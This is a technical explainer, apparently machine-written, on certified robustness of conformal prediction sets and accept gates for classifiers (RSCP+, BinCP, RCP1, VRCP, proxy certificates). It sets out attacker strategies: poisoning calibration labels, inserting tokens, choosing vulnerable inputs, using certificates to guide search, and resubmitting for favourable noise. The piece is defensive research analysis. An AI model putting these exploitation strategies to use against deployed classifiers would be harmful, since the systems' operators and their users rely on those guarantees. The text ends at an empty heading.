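With 256 copies and the same noise and budget, the bound can exclude an answer only if the threshold $\tau$ is below about 0.64. Larger samples relax this condition. A score with a lower threshold would make it easier to meet, and Yan and colleagues looked for one.

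### Transforming the score

Raising the threshold enlarges the sets by adding the answers whose scores lie just above the old threshold. Yan and colleagues therefore reshape the score so that few values fall there. They do this before averaging over noise, so the limit of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ still holds as long as the new score lies between 0 and 1.

The transformation replaces each score with its rank among the true-answer scores of 500 held-out images. A score higher than 90% of those becomes 0.90. An S-shaped curve then pushes the ranks apart:

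$$q(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-0.9)/T}},\qquad T=\frac{1}{400}$$

A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.02 and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.98, so nearly every score is close to 0 or 1. The smoothed score is then roughly the share of noisy copies on which the answer fits worse than it does for 90% of held-out images.

The transformation changes the sets because smoothing averages the scores afterwards. Without smoothing, it would have no effect, because it keeps the scores in the same order (apart from ties). In a test with the original RSCP on CIFAR-10, smoothed sets averaged 1.48 classes before the threshold was raised and 2.11 after. With the transformation, they averaged 1.47 before and 1.78 after, so the increase in set size needed for robustness fell by about half.

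The paper's appendix mistakenly gives the density of transformed scores at the threshold as $1/(4T)$, which would mean $T$ should be large. Differentiating the curve gives $4T$, so $T$ should be small, as it was in the experiments.

On ImageNet the transformation was not enough, so Yan and colleagues also tightened the correction in step 3. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variation in scores between copies, with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variation. If an answer scores nearly the same on all 256 copies, the correction falls from 0.116 to about 0.070, and the sets become informative when $\tau$ is below about 0.72 instead of 0.64. If an answer's scores vary as much as possible, the correction rises to about 0.19. The change still helps because a clearly wrong answer scores near 1 on almost every copy. The correction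 in step 1 has to stay as it is because the operator has no copies of the original image to measure.

### Robust training

The other improvement, robust conformal training, changes the classifier by simulating the whole procedure during training. It splits each batch of images in two, uses one part to set a smoothed threshold, raises that threshold by $\varepsilon/\sigma$, and forms prediction sets for the other part. The training loss penalizes sets that leave out the true class or contain too many others. Thresholds and sets normally change in jumps, so the method replaces them with smooth approximations that allow gradient-based training. Yan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network.

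Training with the smoothing noise appears to be essential for reducing the size of RSCP's sets. On CIFAR-10, an earlier method that trains for small conformal sets without smoothing increased their average size from 2.11 to 3.50 classes, while robust training reduced it to 1.93.

The table shows average set sizes with a 90% target and 256 noisy copies. The first row is for the original RSCP on attacked images, for comparison.

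| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP, sampling error ignored | 2.11 | 14.30 | 16.64 |
| RSCP+ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| RSCP+ and transformation | 2.29 | 26.06 | 1,000 |
| RSCP+, transformation and robust training | 2.29 | 18.30 | not tested |
| RSCP+, transformation and Bernstein correction | 2.15 | not reported | 59.12 |

Yan and colleagues report these results as gains of up to 4.36 times on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. Each figure is the number of classes divided by the average set size, because the baseline lists every class. A dataset with more classes can therefore show a larger gain even if its sets are less useful. At these maximum gains, the CIFAR-10 sets average two or three of 10 classes, which may help a reviewer, while the ImageNet sets average about 59 of 1,000, which gives a gate little useful information.

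Robust training contributed less to the headline gains than it appears to. It made no difference on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet gain comes from the transformation and the Bernstein correction. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the average set size from 26.06 to 18.30 and the standard deviation across 50 random splits of the data from 15.48 to 1.08. Part of this improvement probably came from avoiding splits in which the sets listed every class.

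The same thing happened on ImageNet, where the standard deviation was 135.87. Those numbers are consistent with one of the 50 splits having all 1,000 classes in every prediction set and the other 49 averaging about 40 classes per set. An operator calibrates only once, and could get the one split in 50 where this happens.

Taking more noisy copies helped more than retraining did. The next table gives set sizes with the transformation and, for ImageNet, with the Bernstein correction as well.

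| Noisy copies per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | not reported | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.29 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.09 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.95 | 12.43 | 10.34 |

The model must run separately on each copy, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the main weakness of randomized smoothing. The extra computation is manageable for a small image classifier that can process the copies together. Gendler and colleagues needed 0.031 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image with 256 copies, compared with 0.019 seconds for ordinary conformal prediction. Processing the copies one at a time took 4.9 seconds. Later, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) used tighter bounds to get smaller sets, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with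 a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) needed far fewer copies.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results from an independent test of RSCP+, which used 1,024 copies and much smaller budgets of 0.02 or 0.03. RSCP+ still listed every class on all three datasets. With the transformation, sets averaged 8.4 of 10 classes on CIFAR-10, 26.4 of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 90.6 of 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. The results depended heavily on which images were in the held-out sample, and some samples again produced sets containing every class. Jeary and colleagues trained their classifiers with random crops and flips but without robust training, which may explain part of the difference. Yan and colleagues had constructed an artificial case in which the transformation makes sets slightly larger, but they expected such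 cases to be rare.

### A proof about a different score

Gendler and colleagues proved their theorem for a score that no one could compute, and their algorithm used a different score in its place. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to the algorithm. They nevertheless claimed in their abstract that the method had finite-sample coverage against any attack within the budget.

The experiments could not reveal the problem either. Coverage stayed above 90% under one strong attack, which can happen whether or not the guarantee is valid. The contrived case with 84% coverage would never appear in a test on photographs. Yan and colleagues found the gap and published a correction at the same conference two years after the original paper. Two of them, Romano and Weng, had also worked on the original.

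Correcting the proof also made the method look less useful. With nothing else changed, the same 256 noisy copies supported only a set of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, compared with about two classes in the original results. An operator who buys a certified threshold should therefore ask for the set sizes or acceptance rate of the exact version that the proof covers, including its number of noisy copies. If a vendor proves one version and measures another, the operator may get the proven guarantee without the measured performance.

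## Smaller and cheaper robust prediction sets

RSCP+ had a valid proof, but its prediction sets included every class unless the operator reshaped the scores and ran the model hundreds of times per image. Newer methods offer similar guarantees with smaller sets or fewer runs, and one from 2025 needs only one run. Unless stated otherwise, the budgets below limit the total length of the change to an image, as in RSCP.

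### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

RSCP's bound allows for a worst-case function that scores every noisy copy either 0 or 1, but real scores mostly lie in between. In 2024 Zargarbashi and colleagues used this fact to tighten the bound with CAS, a method that records the share of noisy copies scoring above each of many levels.

Let $P(t)$ be the share of copies scoring above level $t$. The smoothing limit applies to each share separately, and the average score is the area under $P(t)$, so the average after an attack is at most

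$$\int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(P(t)\big)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)dt$$

Suppose half the copies score 0.7, half score 0.9, and $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$. The average is 0.80, and RSCP can only guarantee that an attack will not raise it above 0.91. CAS also uses the fact that no copy scores above 0.9, which remains true under any attack within the budget. Such an attack can raise the share of copies scoring above 0.7 from 50% to at most 69%, so the attacked average is at most $0.7+0.2\times0.69$, or 0.84.

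CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every budget tested, but the tests used 10,000 copies per image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that CAS's sets grew quickly as the number of copies fell below 2,000. On ImageNet with a 90% target, its sets included every class even with 2,000 copies.

### Reducing the score to a yes-or-no test

BinCP (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a single level $\tau$. A noisy copy of the input passes the test for an answer if the answer's nonconformity score on that copy is at most $\tau$.

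1. Choose a required share of passing copies, such as 60%.
2. For each calibration image, find the lowest level at which 60% of its copies pass for the true answer.
3. Treat these levels as nonconformity scores and set $\tau$ by the ordinary conformal rule.
4. Lower the required share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.6)-\varepsilon/\sigma)$, which is 40% when $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$.
5. For a new image, include every answer for which at least 40% of the copies pass.

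With a 90% target, the true answer passes on at least 60% of the copies for 90% of original images. No permitted attack can lower that share below 40%, so the true answer stays in the set. The operator computes the 40% bound once and uses it for every image and answer, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration image.

BinCP also needs fewer copies. It counts passes, so it can use an exact binomial interval, which is usually tighter than the intervals for an average score. It also tolerates more error than RSCP+, because a required share of 40% can fall a long way before every answer qualifies. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies were enough to produce small sets.

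### One noisy copy per input

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, a method that drops averaging. RCP1 adds noise once to each calibration image, runs the model once on the result, and sets an ordinary conformal threshold at a stricter level than the target. For each new image, it adds fresh noise and again runs the model once.

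Adding the same kind of noise to every image keeps the cases exchangeable. Without an attack, the sets therefore contain the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha'$, where $1-\alpha'$ is the stricter level. Now fix the threshold and take one new image. Let $\beta$ be the probability, over that image's noise, that its set contains the true answer. By the smoothing limit, an attack can lower this probability to no less than

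$$c(\beta)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\beta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The operator doesn't know $\beta$ for any image, only that its average is at least $1-\alpha'$. That is enough because $c$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $c(\beta)$ is at least $c$ of the average, so coverage under attack is at least $c(1-\alpha')$. Setting this equal to the target $1-\alpha$ gives

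$$1-\alpha'=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

To get 90% coverage at $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$, the operator calibrates at $\Phi(1.282+0.5)$, or about 96.3%. With 999 calibration scores, the threshold moves from the 900th smallest score to the 963rd.

The worst case is when the prediction set is equally likely to contain the true answer on every image. If that probability is 96.3%, an attack may lower it to 90% on every image. An attack has no effect if the set is certain to contain the true answer on 96.3% of images and certain to miss it on the rest. Real images fall between these extremes, so under attack the set usually contains the true answer more often than the guaranteed rate.

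RCP1's guarantee is weaker than BinCP's in that it holds only on average over the noise. As with RSCP+, the noise must be fresh and unknown to the attacker. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) extends the one-copy idea to decisions to accept, under the same condition. RCP1's sets also vary more than BinCP's from one draw of noise to the next. An attacker who can resubmit the same image gets a new draw each time and may need only one favourable set. The guarantee covers only a single submission.

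### Set sizes and model runs

The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target and noise of $\sigma=0.25$. The BinCP figures combine RCP1's set sizes with the differences between the two methods that Zargarbashi and colleagues report.

| Method and noisy copies | Budget 0.12 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinCP, 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BinCP, 60 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| BinCP, 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10 |
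| BinCP, 150 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| BinCP, 200 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| RCP1, 1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 10 |

At the smallest budget, one copy does about as well as BinCP with 100 copies. At larger budgets, BinCP produces smaller sets if the operator can run 150 copies.

RCP1 fails at a budget of 0.37 because its calibration set is too small. The formula requires calibrating at 99.7%, but with about 205 calibration images even the highest score supports only 99.5%, so every prediction set includes every answer. About 350 images would have been enough for a usable threshold, though the prediction sets might still have been large.

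RSCP+, the older method, compares better with newer methods than its reputation suggests. At nearly the same budget and noise, the best version Yan and colleagues tested produced sets averaging 2.15 classes with 256 copies. But Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that BinCP outperformed RSCP+ in their own comparison, and the two papers used different calibration sets, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

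The advantage of using a single copy is clearer on ImageNet. With a budget of 0.25, RCP1's prediction sets averaged 34 of the 1,000 classes. The improved RSCP+ averaged 59 classes with 256 copies and 20 with 512.

An operator can also use the saved computation to run a better model. For ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues tried a model that removes the noise from an image before a vision transformer classifies it. With one copy per image, this took 33 seconds per 1,000 images on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 71 minutes for 128 copies.

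### Proofs that use no noise

Neural-network verification directly computes limits on each of a model's outputs by following the whole range of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer. Jeary and colleagues' method, VRCP, uses these limits to bound the nonconformity scores. It needs access to the model's internals, but it also handles budgets that limit the change to each pixel separately and models that predict a number.

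On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, VRCP's sets averaged 4.5 classes, compared with 1.7 for ordinary conformal sets. The attack lowered the ordinary sets' coverage only to 87.8%, while VRCP's coverage was 98.6%, far above the 90% target. Much of the added size therefore protects against changes that the test attack did not find or that the verifier could not rule out.

VRCP's sets were much smaller than those of RSCP+ in the same tests, but the noise level used for smoothing put RSCP+ at a large disadvantage. Jeary and colleagues set the noise $\sigma$ to twice the budget $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon/\sigma$ stayed at 0.5 even though the budgets were tiny. Stronger noise would have lowered this ratio, but the classifier would have needed training on noisy images to stay accurate.

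RCP1 and VRCP can be compared more fairly on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. If an attacker can change each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by up to 0.001, which is only about a quarter of one brightness level, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most 0.055. RCP1's guarantee at a budget of 0.06 therefore covers this attack, with sets averaging 2.2 classes. VRCP's sets averaged 2.3 classes for the same per-pixel budget. The classifiers differ, but there is no sign here that smoothing produces larger sets.

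Verification also gets slower as networks grow. Computing the limits took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger CIFAR-100 network. For large networks, Jeary and colleagues expect exact verifiers to be too slow and approximate ones too loose to be useful.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their output never changes by more than their input does. A simple formula then bounds how far an attack can move any score, without noise or a verifier. The extra computation is negligible, even on ImageNet, but the method requires a network of this kind, so an operator cannot simply add it to an existing model.

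Massena and colleagues reported smaller sets than earlier robust methods. The RCP1 paper then reported smaller sets than VRCP and the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10, at budgets around 0.02. RCP1 used a vision transformer in that test, so some of its advantage probably came from a more accurate model. But smoothing works with any classifier, and being able to use such a model is one of its advantages.

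### Measuring what an ordinary threshold is worth

An operator may prefer to keep small ordinary sets and find out how much coverage they would lose under attack. Gendler and colleagues intended their lower bound for this purpose, and Zargarbashi and colleagues generalized it in the CAS paper.

Massena and colleagues found that both versions use the same calibration cases to set the threshold and to measure how well it works, which can make the result too favourable. They correct this by using a separate evaluation set. The corrected bound holds with a chosen probability for all budgets at once, so the operator can see how the guaranteed coverage falls as the attacker's budget grows.

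### Paying at calibration or at test time

To make a set robust, the operator can adjust either the calibration scores or the scores of new cases. To adjust the calibration scores, the operator raises each one to the highest value that a permitted attack could give it, then sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. An attacked case's score cannot exceed its worst-case score, and the worst-case scores are exchangeable, so the usual guarantee applies.

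Adjusting at test time keeps the threshold fixed. The operator lowers each candidate answer's score to the lowest value a permitted change to the image could produce, because the original image might have had that score.

Calibration needs one bound per case, for the true answer only, and new inputs then need no extra computation. Test-time adjustment needs a bound for every answer on every new image, or 1,000 bounds per image on ImageNet. With the CIFAR-100 network, verifying 4,500 calibration images one at a time would take about nine hours, which may be acceptable once, but a seven-second delay on every live case often would not be.

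Test-time adjustment gave slightly smaller sets in VRCP's tests, averaging 22.5 classes on CIFAR-100 compared with 23.7 for calibration-time adjustment. It also lets the operator assume a larger budget for a suspicious source without recalibrating. For CAS, calibration-time adjustment gave smaller sets once the method accounted for sampling error. With BinCP, both adjustments give the same set for ordinary kinds of noise. With RCP1, changing the budget only requires taking the score at a different rank in the same sorted list.

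### How often a gate would act

Average set size can be misleading for a system that acts only when the set holds one answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of a method that returns one answer half the time and all 1,000 classes otherwise. Its sets would average about 500 classes, yet it would be more useful than a method that always returns 100. They therefore also report how many sets are small. The table shows RCP1's results on unaltered ImageNet images with a 90% target.

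| Budget | Average set size | Sets with one answer | Sets with at most ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 13.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.12 | 18.2 | 12.0% | 56.0% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 8.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.50 | 98.5 | 3.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 275.2 | 1.2% | 11.5% |

With a budget of 0.25, the gate would act on 8.2% of images and defer the rest. Doubling the budget would cut the share it acts on to 3.6%.

As with ordinary conformal sets, the guarantee does not apply to the accepted answers alone. At an acceptance rate of 8.2%, all of them could be wrong without violating the guarantee. In tests, small sets contained the true answer more than 90% of the time, but the proof does not establish this.

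An operator can instead bound accepted errors directly, since the one-copy method also works for conformal risk control. The calibration target is then stricter than the promised one:

$$\alpha'=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

To keep wrong acceptances below 1% of submitted cases at $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$, the operator must calibrate at 0.24%. With 999 calibration cases, the gate may then accept one wrong answer in the calibration set, compared with nine for an unattacked system. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on marking pedestrians in street scenes rather than on a gate, with a limit of 15% on the share of pedestrian pixels missed. Making the method robust to a budget of 0.06 increased the marked area from 18.9% to 25.2% of the image, while pedestrians filled only 1.6% of the image.

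### Covering most random changes

In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a weaker guarantee, under which the sets must contain the true answer for most changes drawn at random within the budget rather than for the worst one. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the method takes a high quantile of each case's scores over random changes, then sets a conformal threshold on those quantiles. The sets are smaller, and the operator can choose how many of the random changes to cover.

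This approach protects against sensor noise much better than against an attacker. Near a flat decision boundary, a random change to a CIFAR image typically moves it about 1/55 as far towards the boundary as a deliberate change of the same length, because the image has 3,072 values and most directions of change barely affect its distance to the boundary. A set that covers 99% of random changes can therefore fail against an attacker who searches for the remaining 1%.

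### Tampering with the calibration data

The guarantees so far assume clean calibration data. An attacker who can alter some of that data may make the calibration scores look better than they should, for example by replacing a label that fits its image badly with one that fits well. This would lower the threshold for all later cases and make the prediction sets too small.

CAS includes a defence against tampering with calibration data, which Zargarbashi and colleagues described as the first for conformal prediction. The operator assumes that an attacker has altered at most $k$ calibration cases, then finds the highest threshold that the original data could have produced. The true threshold cannot be higher, so the sets keep their coverage. The search is a standard optimization problem that takes a few minutes for a small calibration set.

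The table shows the results for altered labels on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target. The set sizes are for clean calibration data, so they show how much the defence enlarges the sets when nobody has tampered with the data.

| Labels altered | Coverage, no defence | Coverage, with defence | Set size, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

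Two bad labels did this much damage because the calibration set was small. Changing one case can move the threshold by at most one place in the sorted list of scores, so two bad labels among thousands of cases would hardly matter.

CAS can also defend against altered calibration images. The sets averaged 1.76 of ten classes when an attacker could change three images within a budget of 0.25, and 7.3 when the attacker could change all the images. An operator who can show that most of the calibration data is genuine gets a much more useful guarantee. The same threshold also works with test-time adjustment, which protects against attacks on both the calibration data and new cases. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites a newer defence, EnCP, which uses an ensemble to guarantee robustness to poisoned data.

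## Certifying the decision to accept an answer

A gate makes one decision per case, and certifying that decision can be easier than certifying a whole prediction set. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues do this with a "proxy certificate", which scores a single noisy copy of the input. On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.14, their gate accepts 56% of images. At a similar budget, only about 12% of RCP1's robust sets held a single answer. However, a robust set is guaranteed to usually contain the right answer, whereas a proxy certificate only limits how often the gate accepts an answer that an attacker has changed.

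### False approval

Full randomized smoothing can already certify a label. The model labels 50 noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote, then labels 1,950 more to prove that no change within the budget would alter the result. The proxy certificate replaces those 1,950 runs with one, but the operator must tolerate a small rate of mistakes.

The mistake in question is a false approval, which happens when the gate accepts an input whose predicted label the attacker has flipped. Write $x$ for the clean input, meaning the input before the attack, $\tilde x$ for the altered one, and $f$ for the model's label. The guarantee is

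$$\Pr\big[f(\tilde x)\neq f(x)\ \text{and the gate accepts}\ \tilde x\big]\le\alpha$$

however the attacker picks $\tilde x$ within the budget. The probability is an average over clean inputs, calibration sets and noise.

### Calibrating the gate

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a robust version of conformal risk control in which the operator must find the worst loss that any permitted change could cause on each calibration case. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this search by asking separately whether an attacker could flip the label and how far an attack could raise the chance of acceptance. Calibration then takes four steps.

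1. Collect $n$ clean inputs. Their correct answers are not needed.
2. Run full smoothing on each. If it certifies the label, no permitted change can flip it, and the loss is 0 whatever the gate does.
3. Add noise once to each remaining input and run the model. The loss is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the number of losses, plus one, is at most a share $\alpha'$ of $n+1$. Here $\alpha'$ is the stricter target from one-copy risk control, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\varepsilon/\sigma)$.

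An attacker can flip a label only if the clean input fails the full certificate, and altering the image afterward does not change whether the clean input failed. The attacker can still raise the chance of acceptance, but smoothing limits the increase, and the one-copy argument behind RCP1 extends that limit to the average. The calculation is conservative because it treats every uncertified label as one an attacker could flip.

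With $\alpha=5\%$, a budget of 0.14 and $\sigma=0.5$, the target is $\Phi(-1.645-0.28)$, or about 2.7%. With 500 calibration inputs, the gate may accept at most 12 that lack a full certificate. The target shrinks quickly as the budget grows.

| Budget | Target on clean inputs | Fewest calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 36 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 244 |
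| 0.75 | 0.08% | about 1,200 |

The gate must reject everything if it has fewer calibration inputs than the last column gives. The ImageNet experiments used 200 to 500, so the gate could not accept anything at a budget of 0.75, however good its score was.

Using only the minimum number of calibration inputs is also risky, because the 5% is only an average over calibration sets. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.12 and a clean target of 2.97%, the gate accepted an average of 2.0% of images without a full certificate when calibrated on 50 inputs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between sets. With 500 inputs, the average was 2.8% and the standard deviation was 0.8 points.

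### A gap between the proof and the algorithm

The algorithm as written differs from the proof in one detail, because its gate checks the score of the predicted label. In calibration, that is the label predicted for the clean input, but on a live input it is the label predicted after the attack. Smoothing limits how far an attack can move the score of one fixed label, so the limit doesn't apply when the attack changes the predicted label.

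Suppose a model labels 55% of an image's noisy copies "cat" with low scores and 45% "dog" with high scores. The majority label is "cat", so calibration records no acceptance. An attacker who changes the majority label to "dog" could then get the image accepted about half the time. The effect may be small in practice, since an image whose label flips after a slight change will often have similar scores for both labels. The operator can prevent this attack by using the highest score of any label, both in calibration and in use, although this would probably lower the acceptance rate.

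### Results on ImageNet

The table shows results with $\alpha=5\%$ and $\sigma=0.5$ for a ResNet-50 and for the noise-removing vision transformer pipeline that RCP1 also used. The fifth column gives the share of all images that the gate accepted without a full certificate. The last column follows from the reported acceptance rates and accuracies.

| Model | Budget | Full smoothing accepts | Proxy accepts | Accepted, no full certificate | Wrong among proxy's accepted |
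|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% | 3.3% |
| Transformer | 0 | 91.81% | 95.00% | 5.79% | 37.2% |
| Transformer | 0.25 | 78.96% | 58.56% | 1.83% | 19.8% |
| Transformer | 0.50 | 68.44% | 37.54% | 0.31% | 9.3% |

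At a budget of 0.14, the certification step needs one run of the ResNet instead of 1,950. Including the 50 runs that choose the label, the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a factor of about 39.

The 2.29% error rate is close to the 2.7% target for clean inputs, which shows that the calibration worked but not that the gate resists attack. To test its resistance, Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to break smoothed classifiers, and the average rate of false approvals stayed below 2%. A stronger test would use an adaptive attacker who flips the label and raises the gate's score at the same time.

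Noise-free certificates also need only one run, and their proofs hold for each input rather than on average. The best one in the comparison, LipNeXt-2B, certified the right label on 41.2% of ImageNet images at the same budget of 0.14. The proxy accepted the right label on 48.5% and full smoothing on 56.1%. With one certification run, the proxy therefore certifies more correct answers than LipNeXt-2B, but its guarantee is weaker. In *RRISE*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) also try to avoid repeated sampling, using a learned surrogate to estimate how much an input can change before its label does.

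A variant takes the label and the score from the same noisy copy, so it needs one run in total and no full certificates in calibration. Its guarantee covers a noisy label that differs from the model's label on the clean input. On attacked CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.12, it accepted 39.5%, compared with 44.9% for the main version. At a budget of 0.25, both versions accepted about the same share.

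### Falling back on the full certificate

An operator can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. On the ResNet at a budget of 0.14, this raised the acceptance rate to 72.35%, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing alone. The extra 2.29% of images are those that the proxy accepted but full smoothing would not have, so they are the accepted images most open to attack.

The fallback saves much less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a total of 829 runs per image on average, 2.4 times fewer than full smoothing. That figure assumes the proxy rejects 39.9% of images. With the 56.11% acceptance rate in the main results, it would reject 43.9%, and the average would be about 907 runs. At a budget of 0.5, the saving shrinks to a quarter. An attacker could also increase the operator's computation by submitting inputs that the proxy rejects.

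### Spending more on calibration

The stricter target $\alpha'$ is based on the worst case, in which every input has the same chance of acceptance. A calibration that takes more computation drops this assumption. It draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input, estimates how often the gate would accept that input, and raises each estimate to the highest value an attack could produce. The average of these raised values only has to stay just below $\alpha$.

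For the vision transformer, this increased the acceptance rate from 37.5% to 49.8% at a budget of 0.5. At 0.75, where the ordinary calibration had failed, the gate accepted 38.9% of images. There was no gain at budgets of 0.12 and below. With 400 calibration inputs, the extra sampling takes up to 8 million model runs, about as many as fully smoothing 800 images with this model. The operator does this sampling once, and each live input still needs only one certification run.

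### Results on text

The language-model experiment used RoBERTa-base, a small model, to sort news articles into four topics. Here the noise randomly deletes tokens (words or word fragments), and the budget is the number of tokens an attacker may insert.

| Tokens inserted | Full certificate accepts | Proxy accepts | Accepted, no full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
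| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The full certificate also covers deletions and substitutions, so the proxy accepts fewer texts even though it is meant to cover a narrower attack.

The proxy's guarantee for insertions also appears wrong, because its formula is suited to an attacker who deletes tokens. Suppose a gate accepts a text only if it contains a certain word. Its chance of accepting a clean text without that word is zero, and the formula multiplies this chance by a constant, so the result after an attack is also zero. But an attacker can insert the word, and the noise will sometimes leave it in. Covering even one insertion at a 5% target would require this calibration to use noise that deletes more than 95% of the tokens. The heavier calibration might do better, because it can exclude inputs that already have a full certificate.

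### Unchanged answers can still be wrong

The bound counts only labels flipped by an attack, but a label can also be wrong without one. Calibration doesn't use correct answers, which makes the data easy to collect but means the threshold doesn't reflect accuracy. On the ResNet at a budget of 0.14, 13.5% of the accepted answers were wrong with no attack. Full smoothing has the same weakness, with 20% of its accepted answers wrong.

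The transformer did worse, although it is the stronger model. In the RCP1 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that its accuracy is 88.6% on clean images without added noise. With a budget of zero, the proxy accepted 95% of images and 37% of those answers were wrong, so the noise appears to have greatly reduced accuracy.

An attacker can exploit this without causing any false approvals. ACE leaves every label unchanged, so the bound doesn't count the wrong answers that ACE gets accepted. The noise still limits how many there can be. On the ResNet, the gate accepted wrong answers on 7.6% of all images. If that is the true rate, an attack that stays within the 0.14 budget and changes no labels can raise it to at most $\Phi(-1.434+0.28)$, or about 12.4%. Adding the 5% allowance for flipped labels limits wrong acceptances to about 17%, far above the advertised 5%.

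An operator who cares about wrong or harmful answers should bound them directly with one-copy risk control. This requires calibration inputs with known correct answers, and the label and score for each input should come from the same noisy copy.

A certificate also does not show that an input is genuine. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, points out that attacked inputs can also be certified. If an attacker exceeds the budget and pushes an image far enough into the wrong class, even full smoothing will certify the attacker's label.

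### A share of all inputs

The 5% limit is a percentage of all submitted inputs, not just the accepted ones. If the gate accepts 56.11% of inputs, an attacker could flip up to 8.9% of the accepted answers without violating the guarantee. At an acceptance rate of 29%, the figure is 17%. In the text experiment with five insertions, the gate accepted only 4.5% of texts, so the guarantee would have held even if an attacker had flipped every accepted answer. About 73% of the accepted texts had no full certificate, although an attacker could not necessarily have flipped all of those.

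The guarantee can also be too easy to meet. With no insertions, only 1.5% of the texts lacked a full certificate, so the gate could accept everything and stay well below 5%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues considered bounding the chance that the gate accepts an input given that its label has flipped. They rejected this because, when few labels can flip, the rate depends on a handful of calibration cases and becomes unstable. Even with such a bound, the operator would not know what share of accepted answers an attacker has flipped.

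### When the attacker chooses the clean input

The guarantee holds for any change the attacker makes within the budget, but it assumes that the clean input is drawn at random from the same population as the calibration data. Many attackers can choose the clean input too. If 5% of all cases are falsely approved, and all of those fall within a particular 8% of cases, an attacker who submits only cases from that 8% will get a false approval 62.5% of the time.

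Full smoothing helps an attacker find images that could produce a false approval. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.14, it certified 70.06% of images, so false approvals could come only from the other 29.94%. An average false approval rate of 5% across all images allows a rate of 16.7% within that group. An attacker with access to the model can run the full certificate and discard every image that passes. *Position* also cites earlier work showing that certificates can guide attackers.

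The gate's score further narrows the search for images accepted without a full certificate. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.12, these made up 10% to 11% of images scoring between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold, but only 0.1% of the highest-scoring tenth. The rate varied less by class, from 2.1% for dogs to 3.5% for trucks.

Setting a separate threshold for each class would need far more data. At a budget of 0.5, it would take at least 244 calibration inputs per class, or 244,000 for ImageNet. It would also let the attacker switch the threshold by flipping the label, because the operator sees only the post-attack label.

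Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent inputs when the population drifts. This is reasonable for ordinary drift, but if an attacker supplied some of those inputs, the new calibration data would no longer be clean.

### Repeated attempts

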